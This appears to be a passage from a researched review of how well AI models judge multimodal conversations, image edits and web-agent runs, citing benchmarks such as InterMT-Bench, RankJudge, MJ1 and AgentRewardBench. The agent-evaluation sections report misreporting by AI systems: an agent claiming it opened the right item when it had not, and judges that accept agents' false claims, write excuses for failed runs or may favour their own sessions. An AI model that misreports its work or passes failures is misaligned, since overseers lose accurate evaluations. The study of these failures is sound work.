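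Each judge except Gemini 2.0 Flash also had to choose the better of two turns or two conversations, with no ties allowed. Their average scores ranged from 50% to 55%, where chance is 50%. A year earlier, GPT-4V had agreed with people on 77% of pairs of single answers, excluding ties. GPT-4o did much better on *ProBench* (2025), another benchmark, which compares models on expert tasks with images. It agreed with human annotators 79.9% of the time on which of two models' responses was better.

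The difference probably comes largely from the pairs being judged. *ProBench* compares two different models, and its overall figure covers both single-round and multi-round tasks. In InterMT, both candidates in a pair had already passed the same filters, which tends to make them similar in quality. That similarity can't fully explain the difference, because raters could discard pairs with nearly identical answers, and the people who labelled the remaining pairs agreed with each other on more than 80% of them.

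### Are single turns easier to judge?

Chen and colleagues conclude that models judge single turns more accurately than whole conversations. The average correlation was higher for turns in all twelve set-ups. Across the set-ups, it averaged 0.21 for turns and 0.15 for conversations.

The other two measures don't clearly support it. On average, judges matched 64% of human turn-level scores and 53% of human conversation-level scores. Nearly all of that gap comes from one quality, the fit between text and pictures throughout the conversation, on which judges hardly ever matched people. Without that quality, the conversation-level average is also 64%.

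In the pairwise choices, the judges picked the human favourite about as often for turns as for conversations. The average was higher for turns in five of the ten set-ups and for conversations in the other five. Over all ten, the judges picked the human favourite in 52.7% of turn pairs and 52.5% of conversation pairs.

The smallest correlations can't be statistically significant at the 5% level, although the paper says that all of them are. Gemini 2.0 Flash's correlation of 0.005 on style would be significant only with about 150,000 conversations, almost three times as many as the whole dataset contains. GPT-4o's agreement rates on whole conversations all correspond to whole numbers out of 248, so the test probably used about 248 conversations. With that many, a correlation below about 0.125 isn't significant, and 21 of the 60 conversation-level correlations are below that.

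The same kind of arithmetic suggests there were about 300 pairs of conversations, which gives each pairwise figure a margin of error of nearly 6 points either way. GPT-4.1's 59% on the match between text and pictures differs from 50% by more than that, but most of the other results are consistent with random guessing. So the evidence that single turns are easier to judge than whole conversations is a consistent but modest difference in correlation, and the models did badly on both.

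### Reasons, and naming the crucial steps

In InterMT-Bench, asking judges to explain their judgments gave no consistent gain. For single turns, the average correlation rose for three models and fell for three. For whole conversations, it rose for five of the six, with the largest gains for o4-mini and GPT-4.1 (both from 0.12 to 0.19). But when the judges had to choose between two conversations, giving reasons lowered accuracy for four of the five models, including GPT-4.1, which dropped from 55% to 51%. Using a stronger reasoning model didn't help much either, as o4-mini's average correlation for single turns was lower than GPT-4o's.

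Chen and colleagues found in the explanations that the models mostly compared the response with the guidelines one by one and seldom looked for faults. Human raters wrote more specific criticism. If that is the cause, a longer explanation adds little, because the model never examines the part of the picture or the earlier turn where the fault is.

The models did much better on a third task, also called crucial step recognition, which works differently from the 0–3 score of that name. The judge writes down which steps in the conversation were crucial, which were optional, and whether the assistant completed what the user originally wanted. The best model averaged 4.38 out of 5, which the researchers call near human level.

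GPT-4o graded each answer by comparing it with a reference based on human explanations. It gave a 5 if the answer was flawless or better than the reference and a 4 if it was mostly correct with minor issues. Three human experts then reviewed every grade, and the team kept only those on which the experts agreed sufficiently.

The expert review makes the result more credible than an unchecked model grade. Its drawback is that the grades experts disagreed about may have been for the hardest conversations. GPT-4o was one of the six models under test, so it may have graded its own answers. "Near human" here means close to full marks against a human reference. No separate group of people took the test, so there is no human score to compare with 4.38.

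Still, the same models did worse at scoring. When they had to give a 0–3 score for how well the assistant handled the crucial steps, their correlations with people ranged from −0.02 to 0.35. A model may be able to describe what a conversation was about and whether the task was finished, yet still give scores that poorly match a rater's. The models that did best at naming the steps tended to assess each turn first and then draw an overall conclusion, while weaker ones gave general remarks. Nobody assigned the models to either approach, so better models may simply have been more likely to assess each turn first.

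### Training a judge on human preferences

Chen and colleagues also trained models to predict the raters' choices. They used versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open multimodal model, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The method relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons that is widely used for training on preferences.

The judge gives each response a single number, r, called its reward. The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

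P(A preferred to B) = eʳ⁽ᴬ⁾ / (eʳ⁽ᴬ⁾ + eʳ⁽ᴮ⁾) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, it is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, it is 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward does not change the probability.

Training then reduces the average of this loss over all the human choices:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

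The loss is 0.31 when the judge rates the preferred response higher by 1, 0.69 when it rates both equally, and 1.31 when it rates the rejected response higher by 1. Each training step slightly adjusts the model's parameters to raise the rewards for preferred responses and lower them for rejected ones.

The researchers applied the loss at two levels. In *prefix* training, the two candidates share the conversation up to some point and differ only in the next response. In the vase example, both would have the same first drawing and the same request to move the vase, followed by different new drawings. In *chain* training, the two candidates are complete conversations that start from the same seed question but differ from the first answer onward. The simulated user may then ask different questions in each, so a rater's preference for one conversation could partly reflect differences in the questions.

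Judges trained on single turns captured human preferences better than judges trained on whole conversations. One likely reason is that a prefix label applies to a single response, while a chain label records one choice for a whole conversation, with perhaps five turns and a dozen images, and the model has to infer which differences mattered. A five-turn conversation can also supply five turn-level comparisons instead of one.

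A judge trained on whole conversations could also predict preferences about turns, and the reverse worked, though less well. Chen and colleagues suggest that preferences about a whole conversation reflect what the user wanted from the start, which stays fairly stable, while preferences about a turn depend more on the moment. The weaker transfer from turns to conversations is compatible with the advantage of turn-level training, which concerns how well a judge learns the preferences it is trained on, not how far that learning carries over.

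### Predicting later turns

InterMT tested judge moderation, which means training a judge on human choices in the first few turns of a conversation and having it predict human choices in later ones. For example, a judge might train on turns one to three and predict choices in turns four to six. If this works, people could label the start of each conversation and leave more of the rest to the model.

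Accuracy on later turns improved as Chen and colleagues added more turns to the training data. They kept the amount of data and computing power the same for every group, so the improvement seems to come from seeing later stages of conversations. It shrank as the predicted turns moved further from the training turns. The researchers give three explanations: long-term preferences are harder to learn, early turns become less relevant, and users' intentions change along the way. Their experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

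A team using the method would get the most reliable predictions just after the last human-labelled turn. Errors would be more likely near the end of the conversation, where earlier mistakes have also had time to build up. The study tested only prediction. It did not show real raters the judge's verdicts or have the judge settle their disagreements, so whether moderation improves human labels is untested. A judge trained this way also gives a number without an explanation, so raters have nothing specific to check.

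Chen and colleagues released a trained judge, InterMT-Judge, which they describe as a tool for evaluating each turn, and report that it reached 75% consistency with people. The untrained models had picked the human favourite in 50% to 54% of turn pairs. If the 75% refers to the same kind of choice, training on a few tens of thousands of human preferences helped much more than switching to a stronger general-purpose model, but the judge still agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other on single turns (83% to 86%).

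The researchers set aside a tenth of the data for testing and made sure no seed question appeared in both the training and test sets, which also kept each conversation tree within one set. The 75% therefore reflects performance on new questions, though it is harder to say what the judge learned.

The same people labelled the training and test data under the same guidelines, and the same models and image tools produced the conversations, so the trained judge's 75% result doesn't show how it would perform with new raters, guidelines or models. The trained judge could have learned the team's habits, such as how heavily to penalise a small mismatch, while the untrained models had only the written guidelines. It may also have learned to recognise which model wrote an answer. People would usually prefer GPT-4o's answers to those of LLaVA-1.5-7B, so a judge that could tell their styles apart would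 often be right without checking the images. Testing it on conversations from assistants not used in the dataset would show how well the 75% result holds up.

The image encoder also stayed fixed during training, so training could change how the judge weighed the encoder's output but could not make the encoder pick up details it had been missing.

### Asking narrower questions

A score for helpfulness over a whole conversation combines dozens of observations. Dividing the judgment into questions that each have a definite answer can make it easier. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with Chinese text conversations of 12 to 76 turns. In one example, a user mentions cat hair on the couch and, more than 40 turns later, asks which flowers to buy. Lilies are poisonous to cats, so an assistant that recommends them has failed to account for the user's cat.

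The researchers fixed each task's correct answer and checklist before adding any irrelevant turns. The 209 tasks have 6,317 checklist items in total. For five of the six types of task, three model judges (GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro) decided separately whether a response satisfied each item. An ordinary program checked responses for the sixth type, which tests exact formatting and numbers.

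Over 77,481 decisions, pairs of judges agreed 94.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.835 (in a version for more than two raters). Kappa was highest, at 0.865, when the assistant had to pick out objects that met several conditions. It was between 0.77 and 0.79 for three other types of task, including working out what a word like "it" referred to. One judge gave scores 3 to 4 points higher than the others, but all three ranked the assistants in almost the same order.

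This is far more consistent than anything in InterMT-Bench, but it is agreement between models, not with people.

The conversations are also easier to judge than their length suggests. The judges had the full history, but for the flower question the essential item is whether the response recommends a plant that is toxic to cats, which a judge can check from the final response alone. The person who wrote the item has already found the early remark and decided that it matters. Checklists may be the best available way to get consistent verdicts on long conversations, but they leave much of the difficult reading to whoever prepares the list. They also miss any fault that nobody anticipated, such as an extra finger or garbled lettering on a sign in an image.

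### Finding one planted fault

A judge can also give the right verdict for the wrong reason. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with pairs of text conversations about machine learning papers, medical research and company filings. In each pair, one conversation has a single fault planted in one turn. The judge has to identify the better conversation, the turn with the fault and which of seven types the fault belongs to. It gets credit only if all three answers are right.

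These errors develop over a conversation or are easy to overlook in it, such as contradicting an earlier statement, forgetting an instruction, or inventing an answer that the source document doesn't contain. Tang and colleagues generated the two conversations separately, because if they differed by only one altered sentence, a judge could find it by comparing them line by line. Both conversations include a situation that invites the same error. For an invented answer, the user in each conversation asks something the document doesn't cover, and the better assistant admits that it doesn't know while the worse one makes something up.

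GPT-5.5 wrote 1,200 pairs, and automated checks for coherence, correct placement of the fault and factual support left 821. The team dropped another 118 on which every judge got the same result, because those pairs can't be used to tell judges apart. They inspected 120 of the remaining 703 and found problems in 17, mostly among the pairs that judges found hardest. In any test of judges, some of the hardest items may be hard because their labels are doubtful. The published set excludes those 17 pairs and the hardest 5%.

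To rank 21 judges, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model again, this time treating each test as a contest between a judge and a pair of conversations. The judge wins if it gets all three answers right. Scores are on the Elo scale used in chess. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1,959 points and GPT-5.5 second with 1,867. The 92-point gap means that Gemini's odds of getting all three answers right on any given pair were about 1.7 times those of GPT-5.5. The weakest judge, the small open model gpt-oss-20b, scored 762.

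GPT-5.5 ranked second among the judges partly because it had written the conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the order of the other judges barely changed.

Weak judges gave "evasion", meaning an answer that avoids the question, as the fault far too often. At the bottom of the ranking, evasion's share of answers was 41.6 percentage points too high. These judges had presumably detected that something was unsatisfactory without identifying what it was. Opus 4.7 had a related weakness and ranked below an older and smaller Claude model. Tang and colleagues wrote four new prompts based on its mistakes, but none raised it to the level of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. They suspect that Opus 4.7 decided too quickly, because it could choose how long to think.

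The form of the verdict also affected how the judges ranked. When they scored each conversation from 1 to 10 without seeing the other, their ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with their ranking on pairwise comparisons, so the judges that compared conversations well usually, but not always, scored them well too.

### Length or images?

These text-only results show that judges can fail on conversations without images. They don't show how much of the poor performance on InterMT-Bench came from conversation length and how much from images. Elo points only rank judges against each other, so they can't be compared with a 53% success rate, and *RankJudge* did not test the same material at different lengths. The text-only tests also used models about a year newer, so part of the difference may be due to progress. No results for 2026 models on InterMT-Bench appear to have been published that could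 be used to check this.

In the single-turn results from InterMT, averaged over the twelve set-ups, the judges' correlation with people was 0.30 for the match between text and picture, the highest of all nine qualities, but only 0.08 for visual quality. Text quality and coherence with earlier turns, which are not mainly about pictures, fell in between at 0.21 and 0.25. These scores suggest that the judges were relatively good at comparing a picture with a description but very poor at noticing the distortions and unnatural details that bothered people.

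Two of the turn-level qualities have close counterparts for the whole conversation, so comparing them gives a rough idea of the effect of length. The correlation fell from 0.25 for coherence in a single turn to 0.19 for context awareness, its counterpart for the whole conversation. For the match between text and pictures, it fell from 0.30 to 0.15, with a drop in all twelve set-ups. This larger drop would make sense if following several pictures at once were harder than following several passages of text.

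The comparison is only suggestive, because the wording of the criteria differs between levels and the judges' scores for the conversation-level match between text and pictures were unusually far from the human ones. In the pairwise choices, the drop is only from 54% to 53%.

A proper test would use the same conversations throughout and vary one thing at a time. Some judges would see the full record and others only the last two turns, and the fault would be visible in both. Some would see the pictures and others detailed captions. If captions raised accuracy, the judge's problem would be reading the images. If shortening the record helped by the same amount with pictures and with captions, length would be the main obstacle. The captions would have to be written carefully, because a judge reading them would miss any visual fault they left out. People would also have to label each version separately,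 since a rater who sees only captions lacks the same information as the judge.

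## Judging images made and revised over several turns

Suppose a user asks an image editor to give the woman in a photograph a red coat, then to move her to a beach, and then to remove her dog. A judge of the third edit has to check that the dog is gone and that the woman, the coat and the beach have stayed the same. It also has to check that the new picture has no visual errors, such as extra fingers or a shadow left behind by the dog.

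Errors that build up over several edits are harder to see. Image generators often redraw the whole picture for each edit, so the woman's face may change a little every time. If each edit kept 95% of the details that should stay, only about 66% would be left after eight edits (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). A judge that compares each picture only with the one before it might reasonably accept each of the eight small changes. The total change is visible only in a comparison with the original picture, which *MTEdit* provides for this check.

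Most evidence on how well models make these checks comes from single edits or single responses. One exception is the Image Reconstruction Game of June 2026, where people and model judges rated pictures that had gone through rounds of correction.

### Up to ten attempts at a target picture

Hakimov and colleagues chose 140 target pictures, 20 from each of seven types: simple shapes, geometry diagrams, function graphs, line graphs, bar charts, pie charts and photographs. One model, the describer, sees the target and writes a description of up to 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). An image generator, which never sees the target, draws a picture from the description. The describer then compares the drawing with the target and either sends corrections or declares it close enough. Hakimov and colleagues paired each of two describers (GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B) with each of two generators (Google's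 Gemini 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5).

The model describing the image also has to judge, since it must find what is wrong with each drawing and decide when to stop. Qwen did both poorly. In one correction to a graph, it asked for a vertical axis "from -5 to 6, not -5 to 6". Its sessions ended after a single drawing 61% of the time with Gemini and 76% with GPT-Image-1.5, although the judges gave the final drawings from its sessions only about 7 out of 10 on average.

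Three of the researchers rated only the 140 sessions that GPT-5.2 played with GPT-Image-1.5. Like the three model judges, they scored the likeness and chose the closer of the first and final drawings. LipSim, a program that measures how similar two images look, also chose between the two drawings.

| Compared with the human raters | Correlation of scores | Same choice of drawing | Cohen's kappa |
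|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.56 | 60.9% | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | 54.9% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.41 | 48.9% | −0.01 |
| LipSim | not tested | 54.9% | 0.06 |
| One human rater with another (average) | 0.48 | 65.2% | 0.29 |

Hakimov and colleagues describe even the best judge's agreement with people as only slight to fair, and too low for practical use. But people didn't agree much with each other either. Their pairwise figures imply that all three chose the same drawing in only 67 of the 140 sessions. GPT-5.2's 60.9% comes from the 133 sessions with more than one drawing, so its margin of error is about 8 points, and the 65.2% agreement between people falls within that range. So the experiment doesn't show that GPT-5.2 was worse at this choice than another person would be.

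The judges look better on the likeness scores. If the researchers compared each judge with the average of the three raters, a fourth person as consistent as those three would have reached a correlation of about 0.59. GPT-5.2 reached 0.56, so it ranked the drawings about as well as that person would have.

All three models scored the final drawings higher than people did. People gave them an average of 6.0, while Claude gave 6.7, GPT-5.2 gave 7.1 and Qwen gave 7.5. Subtracting a fixed amount would not correct this, because the gap depended on the type of picture. GPT-5.2 scored bar charts and geometry diagrams about 2 points higher than people did, photographs 0.6 points higher and function graphs only 0.2. A judge may detect that a photograph looks different more easily than it detects a wrong bar height. A researcher would therefore need human scores for charts to set a pass mark for them.

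### Did the corrections help?

Whether repeated correction helped depended on which model drew the pictures. With GPT-5.2 writing the descriptions, the three judges preferred the final drawing to the first in 62% to 82% of sessions when Gemini drew, but in only 46% to 49% when GPT-Image-1.5 did. People rated only the GPT-Image-1.5 sessions, so the evidence that repeated correction works with Gemini comes from the three judges, whose choices agreed only weakly with people's.

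A judge may also prefer the final drawing because the first one was bad. When the researchers cut GPT-5.2's messages to 10 tokens, GPT-5.2 as judge preferred the final drawing to the first 93% of the time, compared with 49% at 200 tokens. Yet it gave the final drawings an average score of 5.6 with the short messages and 7.1 with the long ones. A team that reported only the preference rates would wrongly conclude that the short messages were better.

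The judges' task was also simpler than judging a whole editing session. They saw the target and one or two drawings but not the corrections, so they did not have to work out which turn introduced a mistake or whether a correction had damaged something that was already right. They could also compare the drawings with the target, whereas ordinary editing has no picture of the finished result to compare against.

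### Did the judges favour their own sessions?

GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B both described pictures and judged the results, so either could have favoured the sessions it had guided. Claude took no part in the game, so its judgments serve as a comparison.

Hakimov and colleagues' average scores show little sign of favouritism. Qwen scored GPT-5.2's sessions 0.6 points higher than its own. GPT-5.2 scored its own sessions 0.7 points higher than Qwen's, while Claude scored GPT-5.2's sessions 0.4 points higher than Qwen's. The 0.3-point difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude could be mild self-preference by GPT-5.2 or greater sensitivity to real differences. GPT-5.2 also scored Gemini's drawings higher than those of GPT-Image-1.5, a model from its own developer.

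GPT-5.2's choices between first and final drawings give more reason to suspect bias. With Gemini drawing, GPT-5.2 preferred the final picture, made after its own corrections, in 82% of sessions, compared with 62% for Claude and 63% for Qwen. But with GPT-Image-1.5 drawing, the three models' rates were within 3 percentage points of each other. Human ratings of the Gemini sessions would help settle whether GPT-5.2 was biased or better at seeing the improvement.

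### Single edits and illustrated responses

Multimodal RewardBench 2, a benchmark from December 2025, covers more kinds of output but doesn't include series of revisions to the same image. Each item has a prompt, two responses and a human preference between them. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating an image from text, editing an image, producing a response that interleaves text and images, and reasoning about images. *MJ1* reports the following accuracies, where guessing would give 50%.

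| Judge | Text to image | Editing | Interleaved | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 66.6% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| MJ1 (2026) | 80.2% | 78.1% | 73.5% | 76.4% | 77.0% |

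Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the general-purpose models tested, picked the response people preferred in about three-quarters of the editing and interleaved pairs. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the table, so the scores reflect what models could do in late 2025 more than the limit of what they can do.

Accuracy varies widely within a task. Gemini 3 Pro was right 85% of the time on edits that add a lot of text, such as turning a photograph into a poster, and 69% of the time on edits that combine several input pictures. The combined pictures are probably harder to judge because the judge has to check what the editor kept from each input.

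The reasoning results also suggest that a picture in an answer can sway a judge toward that answer. GPT-5 agreed with people 88% of the time when they preferred an answer with an image to one without, but only 39% of the time when they preferred the answer without an image. The gap was smaller for Gemini 3 Pro, at 86% and 70%. This would be a problem in a conversation where the assistant adds an unnecessary picture at every turn.

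Of the four tasks, the interleaved task is the closest to a multi-turn record. *MJ1* describes it as judging multi-turn conversations with images, and the criteria include whether the images in a response are consistent with each other. But the judge compares two candidate responses to a prompt, and neither contains a long chain of corrections.

### Training a judge to look before it scores

Haize Labs, a company that tests AI systems, trained the judge MJ1 from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open model that uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The company wanted to fix a weakness in multimodal models, which pay less attention to images as their answers get longer. A judge that gives its score at the end may therefore rely mostly on what it has already written.

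*MJ1* requires the judge to work in five steps:

1. Describe the images in the prompt and in both responses.
2. List the claims each response makes that can be checked.
3. Check each claim against the descriptions from step 1.
4. Compare the responses on the criteria for the task, such as whether an edit preserved the rest of the picture.
5. Give each response a score from 1 to 10, with no ties.

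Prompting the untrained model to follow these steps raised its accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on 500 editing pairs and from 53.4% to 55.1% on 500 reasoning pairs. These gains are modest for samples of that size.

The developers then trained the model on examples of such reasoning, and after that with reinforcement learning. The reward for each verdict is the sum of three parts: up to 0.2 for following the format, 1 for choosing the response people preferred, and 1 for giving the same verdict regardless of the order of the responses.

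To test whether order affects the judge, the training program swaps the two responses and all references to them in steps 1 to 3. It then deletes steps 4 and 5, and the judge writes them again. Suppose the judge first gave picture X, in position A, an 8 and picture Y, in position B, a 6. After the swap, X is in position B, so B should get the higher score. A judge that still prefers A does not earn the reward. Before the developers added this reward, the judge chose A about twice as often as B, even though the right answers were evenly split between them. Afterwards, it chose them almost equally often.

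The swap can miss errors in the model's original descriptions of the images, because the model keeps those descriptions. If it failed to notice a sixth finger in step 1, the omission moves with the picture and the verdict can still be consistent. The formula also gives a wrong but consistent verdict the same reward as a right but inconsistent one (1.2 points each with perfect format). The developers acknowledge that a model could in principle learn to be consistent without using the images, though they think this would be difficult.

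After training, accuracy on edits rose from the base model's 59.5% to 78.1%. *MJ1* reports no comparison with a model trained on the same data without the five steps and the order reward, so how much they contributed is unclear. The 38,000 examples of edits in the training data could account for much of the gain.

MJ1 leads Gemini 3 Pro by only 0.7 points overall and trails it on interleaved responses and reasoning. Its training data covered image generation, editing and reasoning but had no separate set of interleaved responses. MJ1 also improved least over its base model on interleaved responses, by 16 points compared with 19 to 20 on the other tasks. Skill at judging single pictures seems to carry over to longer illustrated responses, but not completely.

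### When criteria conflict

A single preference can hide a trade-off. One editor might turn the woman's coat the right red but alter her face, while another keeps her face but leaves one sleeve blue. The first follows the request better, and the second better preserves the rest of the image. If a judge picks one image overall and then prefers it on every criterion, the user can't weigh one strength against the other.

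*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability on text answers about images. The benchmark has 425 pairs of answers, of which 299 are open-ended, such as captions, and 126 involve reasoning, such as mathematics with a diagram. Three annotators compared each pair on one criterion at a time. For open-ended answers, the criteria were completeness, use of visual detail, freedom from invented facts, expressiveness and clarity. They favoured different answers on different criteria in 69% of the open-ended pairs and 87% of the reasoning pairs.

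Three measures capture different parts of the problem:

| Measure | What the judge must do | Best score, open-ended | Best score, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralistic accuracy | Match people on every criterion for a pair | 32.8% (o4-mini) | 53.2% (o4-mini) |
| Trade-off sensitivity | Choose different answers on at least one pair of criteria where people did | 66.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 84.4% (GPT-4o) |
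| Conflict matching | Match people on both criteria in a conflicting pair | 44.9% (GPT-4o) | 65.8% (o4-mini) |

The low figure of 32.8% is roughly what ordinary mistakes on individual criteria would produce. OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 69.7% of individual open-ended criteria, and each pair had an average of 3.3 criteria. If its errors were independent, it would get every criterion right on about 30% of pairs (0.697³·³). The trade-off result is better evidence of a separate problem, since even the best judge recognised none of the conflicts in a third of the open-ended pairs that had them.

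Xiong and colleagues also made the test hard on purpose by discarding pairs on which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all agreed about the overall winner. The scores therefore don't reflect how well judges do on typical answers. The 25 judges they tested are from 2025 or earlier.

Training on overall preferences can make a judge worse at detecting trade-offs. In *Multi-Crit*, UnifiedReward, a judge built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was better than its base model at assessing how well a reasoning answer used the image (64% compared with 47%), but its trade-off sensitivity on reasoning answers fell from 66% to 22%. It had presumably learned to pick one winner and favor it on every criterion. *Multi-Crit* did not test edited images, but this result is a reason to train and test image-editing judges separately on whether an edit follows the request and whether it preserves the picture.

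### Flaws that judges miss

Model judges have long had difficulty with malformed images. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025), more than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of generated images on six qualities and overall. GPT-4o was the best general-purpose judge, but its agreement with people, measured by kappa, was only 0.152 on anatomy and 0.117 on artifacts (visible generation errors). It did best, at 0.229, on whether the requested objects were present. These figures are lower than they would be for a simple choice between two images, because the scale had five levels and kappa gave no credit for near misses. The correlation for anatomy was 0.40.

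Anatomy was GPT-4o's second-best quality in those comparisons, but a separate test with computer-rendered human bodies gives stronger evidence of a weakness. Parthasarathy and colleagues generated 50,000 images, half with normal joint positions and half with abnormal ones, and people were clearly better than the models at telling them apart. In this test, the judge is shown one body at a time and has to judge whether its joints bend normally, whereas in a pair it can pick the less distorted figure. An editing session usually produces one picture per turn, so it is more like the single-body test. The models were GPT-4o and others from its time, and their scores may be a poor guide to current judges.

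A more recent result concerns content that an editor should have kept. In *Modality Maturity Index*, Patel, Hupkes and Strader (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash grade outputs from three models that could use tools to create images, audio and video. The judge checked each output against a rubric and passed it only if it met every criterion. People marked the same outputs right or wrong without seeing the rubric. On 415 image outputs, the judge and the human annotator agreed 66.5% of the time. Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement much as Cohen's kappa does, was 0.28.

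Some of this disagreement comes from the rubrics, since a strict list can reject a good answer that its writer didn't foresee. But Patel and colleagues examined a small sample of outputs that the judge had passed and people had failed, and most were edits that did not stay true to the original image or video. The judge had received the original, so missing information doesn't explain these errors. The rubrics may have contributed, because their writers aimed for criteria that a judge could check from the output alone. A criterion such as "the house is unchanged" doesn't fit that aim, because checking it requires the original.

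Judges can also react to things unrelated to the edit. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) tested five judges on 1,196 single edits. The study added cues meant to leave the quality of the edit unchanged, then measured whether scores moved more than they did when the judge rated the same picture again. All five judges gave higher ratings when told that most other evaluators liked an edit. A sticker covering at most 4% of the picture changed scores more than adjusting the brightness or colour of the whole image did. With the sticker, GPT-5.5's scores for preserving detail moved by an average of almost 2 points out of 10, compared with about 0.9 when it judged the same picture again.

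Although the researchers checked that the sticker left the requested change intact, a judge asked about preserved detail has good reason to object to a sticker that was not in the original. The effect of answer order is harder to justify. When Huang and colleagues swapped the positions of two edits, Qwen 3.5 gave inconsistent verdicts for 60.9% of pairs, compared with 10.5% when it saw the same order twice. A common remedy is to run both orders and keep a verdict only when the same edit wins both times. For Qwen 3.5, that would leave a usable verdict on at most 39% of the pairs.

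## Judging whether an agent finished its task on screen

One task in Rosset and colleagues' study asked a shopping agent for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the right filters for age, distance and certification and sorted the cars by price, but the car it reported was not the cheapest in the filtered results. Its work looked careful, and a human rater at first gave it credit.

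The cheaper car isn't visible in the last screenshot, so a judge that receives only that one will miss it. A judge that receives every screenshot, often dozens, can still overlook it, as the rater did. Other failures don't show on screen at all, such as when an agent edits a note and closes the app without saving. Judges of agents differ mainly in how they look for evidence, which can matter as much as the model behind the judge.

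### Twelve judges against expert labels

*AgentRewardBench* was the first benchmark built to test model judges of web agents. It contains 1,302 recorded runs from four agents, which attempted 351 tasks such as shopping, posting on forums and updating company IT records. Six researchers who work on web agents labelled the runs. A second expert also labelled every run by one agent on one group of tasks, and the two experts' success labels matched for 89.3% of those runs.

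Most of the twelve judges received the agent's actions and written reasoning but only the final page, either as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page). GPT-4o had the highest precision, the share of a judge's passes that are correct, at 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed had failed.

Only about 27% of the trajectories were successes. At that rate, in 1,000 runs GPT-4o would pass about 227 of the 273 successes and about 98 of the 727 failures, a false pass rate of roughly 14% rather than three in ten. This figure may still make GPT-4o look better than it is, because in 70% of the failures the agent ran out of steps, and an unfinished run is presumably easy to recognise. If all the false passes came from runs that the agent ended itself, the false pass rate on those failures would be about 45%.

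Many errors came from the judge accepting the agent's account of what it had done. One agent had to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. It found Cocoa Puffs, put them in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that it had purchased them. Another agent had to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second item in the first row and described it as the right one. The judge had no screenshot and repeated the claim.

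Giving the judge more to look at didn't reliably help. GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% with the final screenshot, 61.5% with the accessibility tree and 62.1% with both.

The experts' labels also showed that scripted checks, the small programs that many benchmarks use to decide whether an agent succeeded, recognised only 55.9% of the successes. One script rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because it accepted only the park's name. On VisualWebArena, a set of tasks that depend on pictures, the experts gave the GPT-4o agent a success rate of 35.9%. The GPT-4o judge gave it 47.8%, and the scripts gave it 17.4%.

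Expert labels can be wrong as well. Rosset and colleagues had their own expert re-examine 30 runs labelled as successes in *AgentRewardBench*, and the expert disputed 8. In one, the agent had to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one showing a phone screenshot. With only 30 runs, the true share of disputable successes could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. The audit didn't cover runs labelled as failures, so it can't show how many of those should have passed.

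Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of success. Under Rosset and colleagues' guidelines, an agent told to buy something succeeds if it stops at payment because nobody has given it permission to spend money. *AgentRewardBench*'s experts failed the cereal agent for not completing the purchase.

### Agreement bias

In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) gave judges the full sequence of screenshots and actions, and the judges still approved a large share of failed runs. The researchers call this tendency agreement bias. Their result means that seeing only the final page can't fully explain false passes.

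They collected about 1,300 trajectories from VisualWebArena and from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop programs. The agents had succeeded on 47% of the VisualWebArena tasks and 22% of the OSWorld tasks. The team used scripted checks in place of human labels. Because these checks can be unreliable, they first corrected clear mistakes in the VisualWebArena scripts. The corrected scripts agreed almost perfectly with human labels on a separate set of trajectories.

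The 14 judge set-ups detected between 34% (Gemini 2.5 Lite) and 78% (GPT-5) of the failures, and recognised between 80% and 96% of the successes. A judge with high recall for successes can therefore seem accurate while passing half or more of the failures.

The bias also appeared when the judge and the agent came from different model families, so favouritism towards a judge's own family doesn't explain it. It was worse with weaker judges and with stronger agents. The judges' written reasoning often contained excuses for the agent. In an extreme case, the judge approved an answer that nothing in the agent's trajectory supported.

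The answer options had some effect on the judges' accuracy. The judges normally chose between success, partial success and failure, and only full success counted as a pass. When Andrade and colleagues allowed only success or failure, the share of failures the judges detected on VisualWebArena fell from 47% to 36%. Without a middle option, a judge presumably counts a partly finished task as a success.

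### Why voting and ready-made rubrics did little

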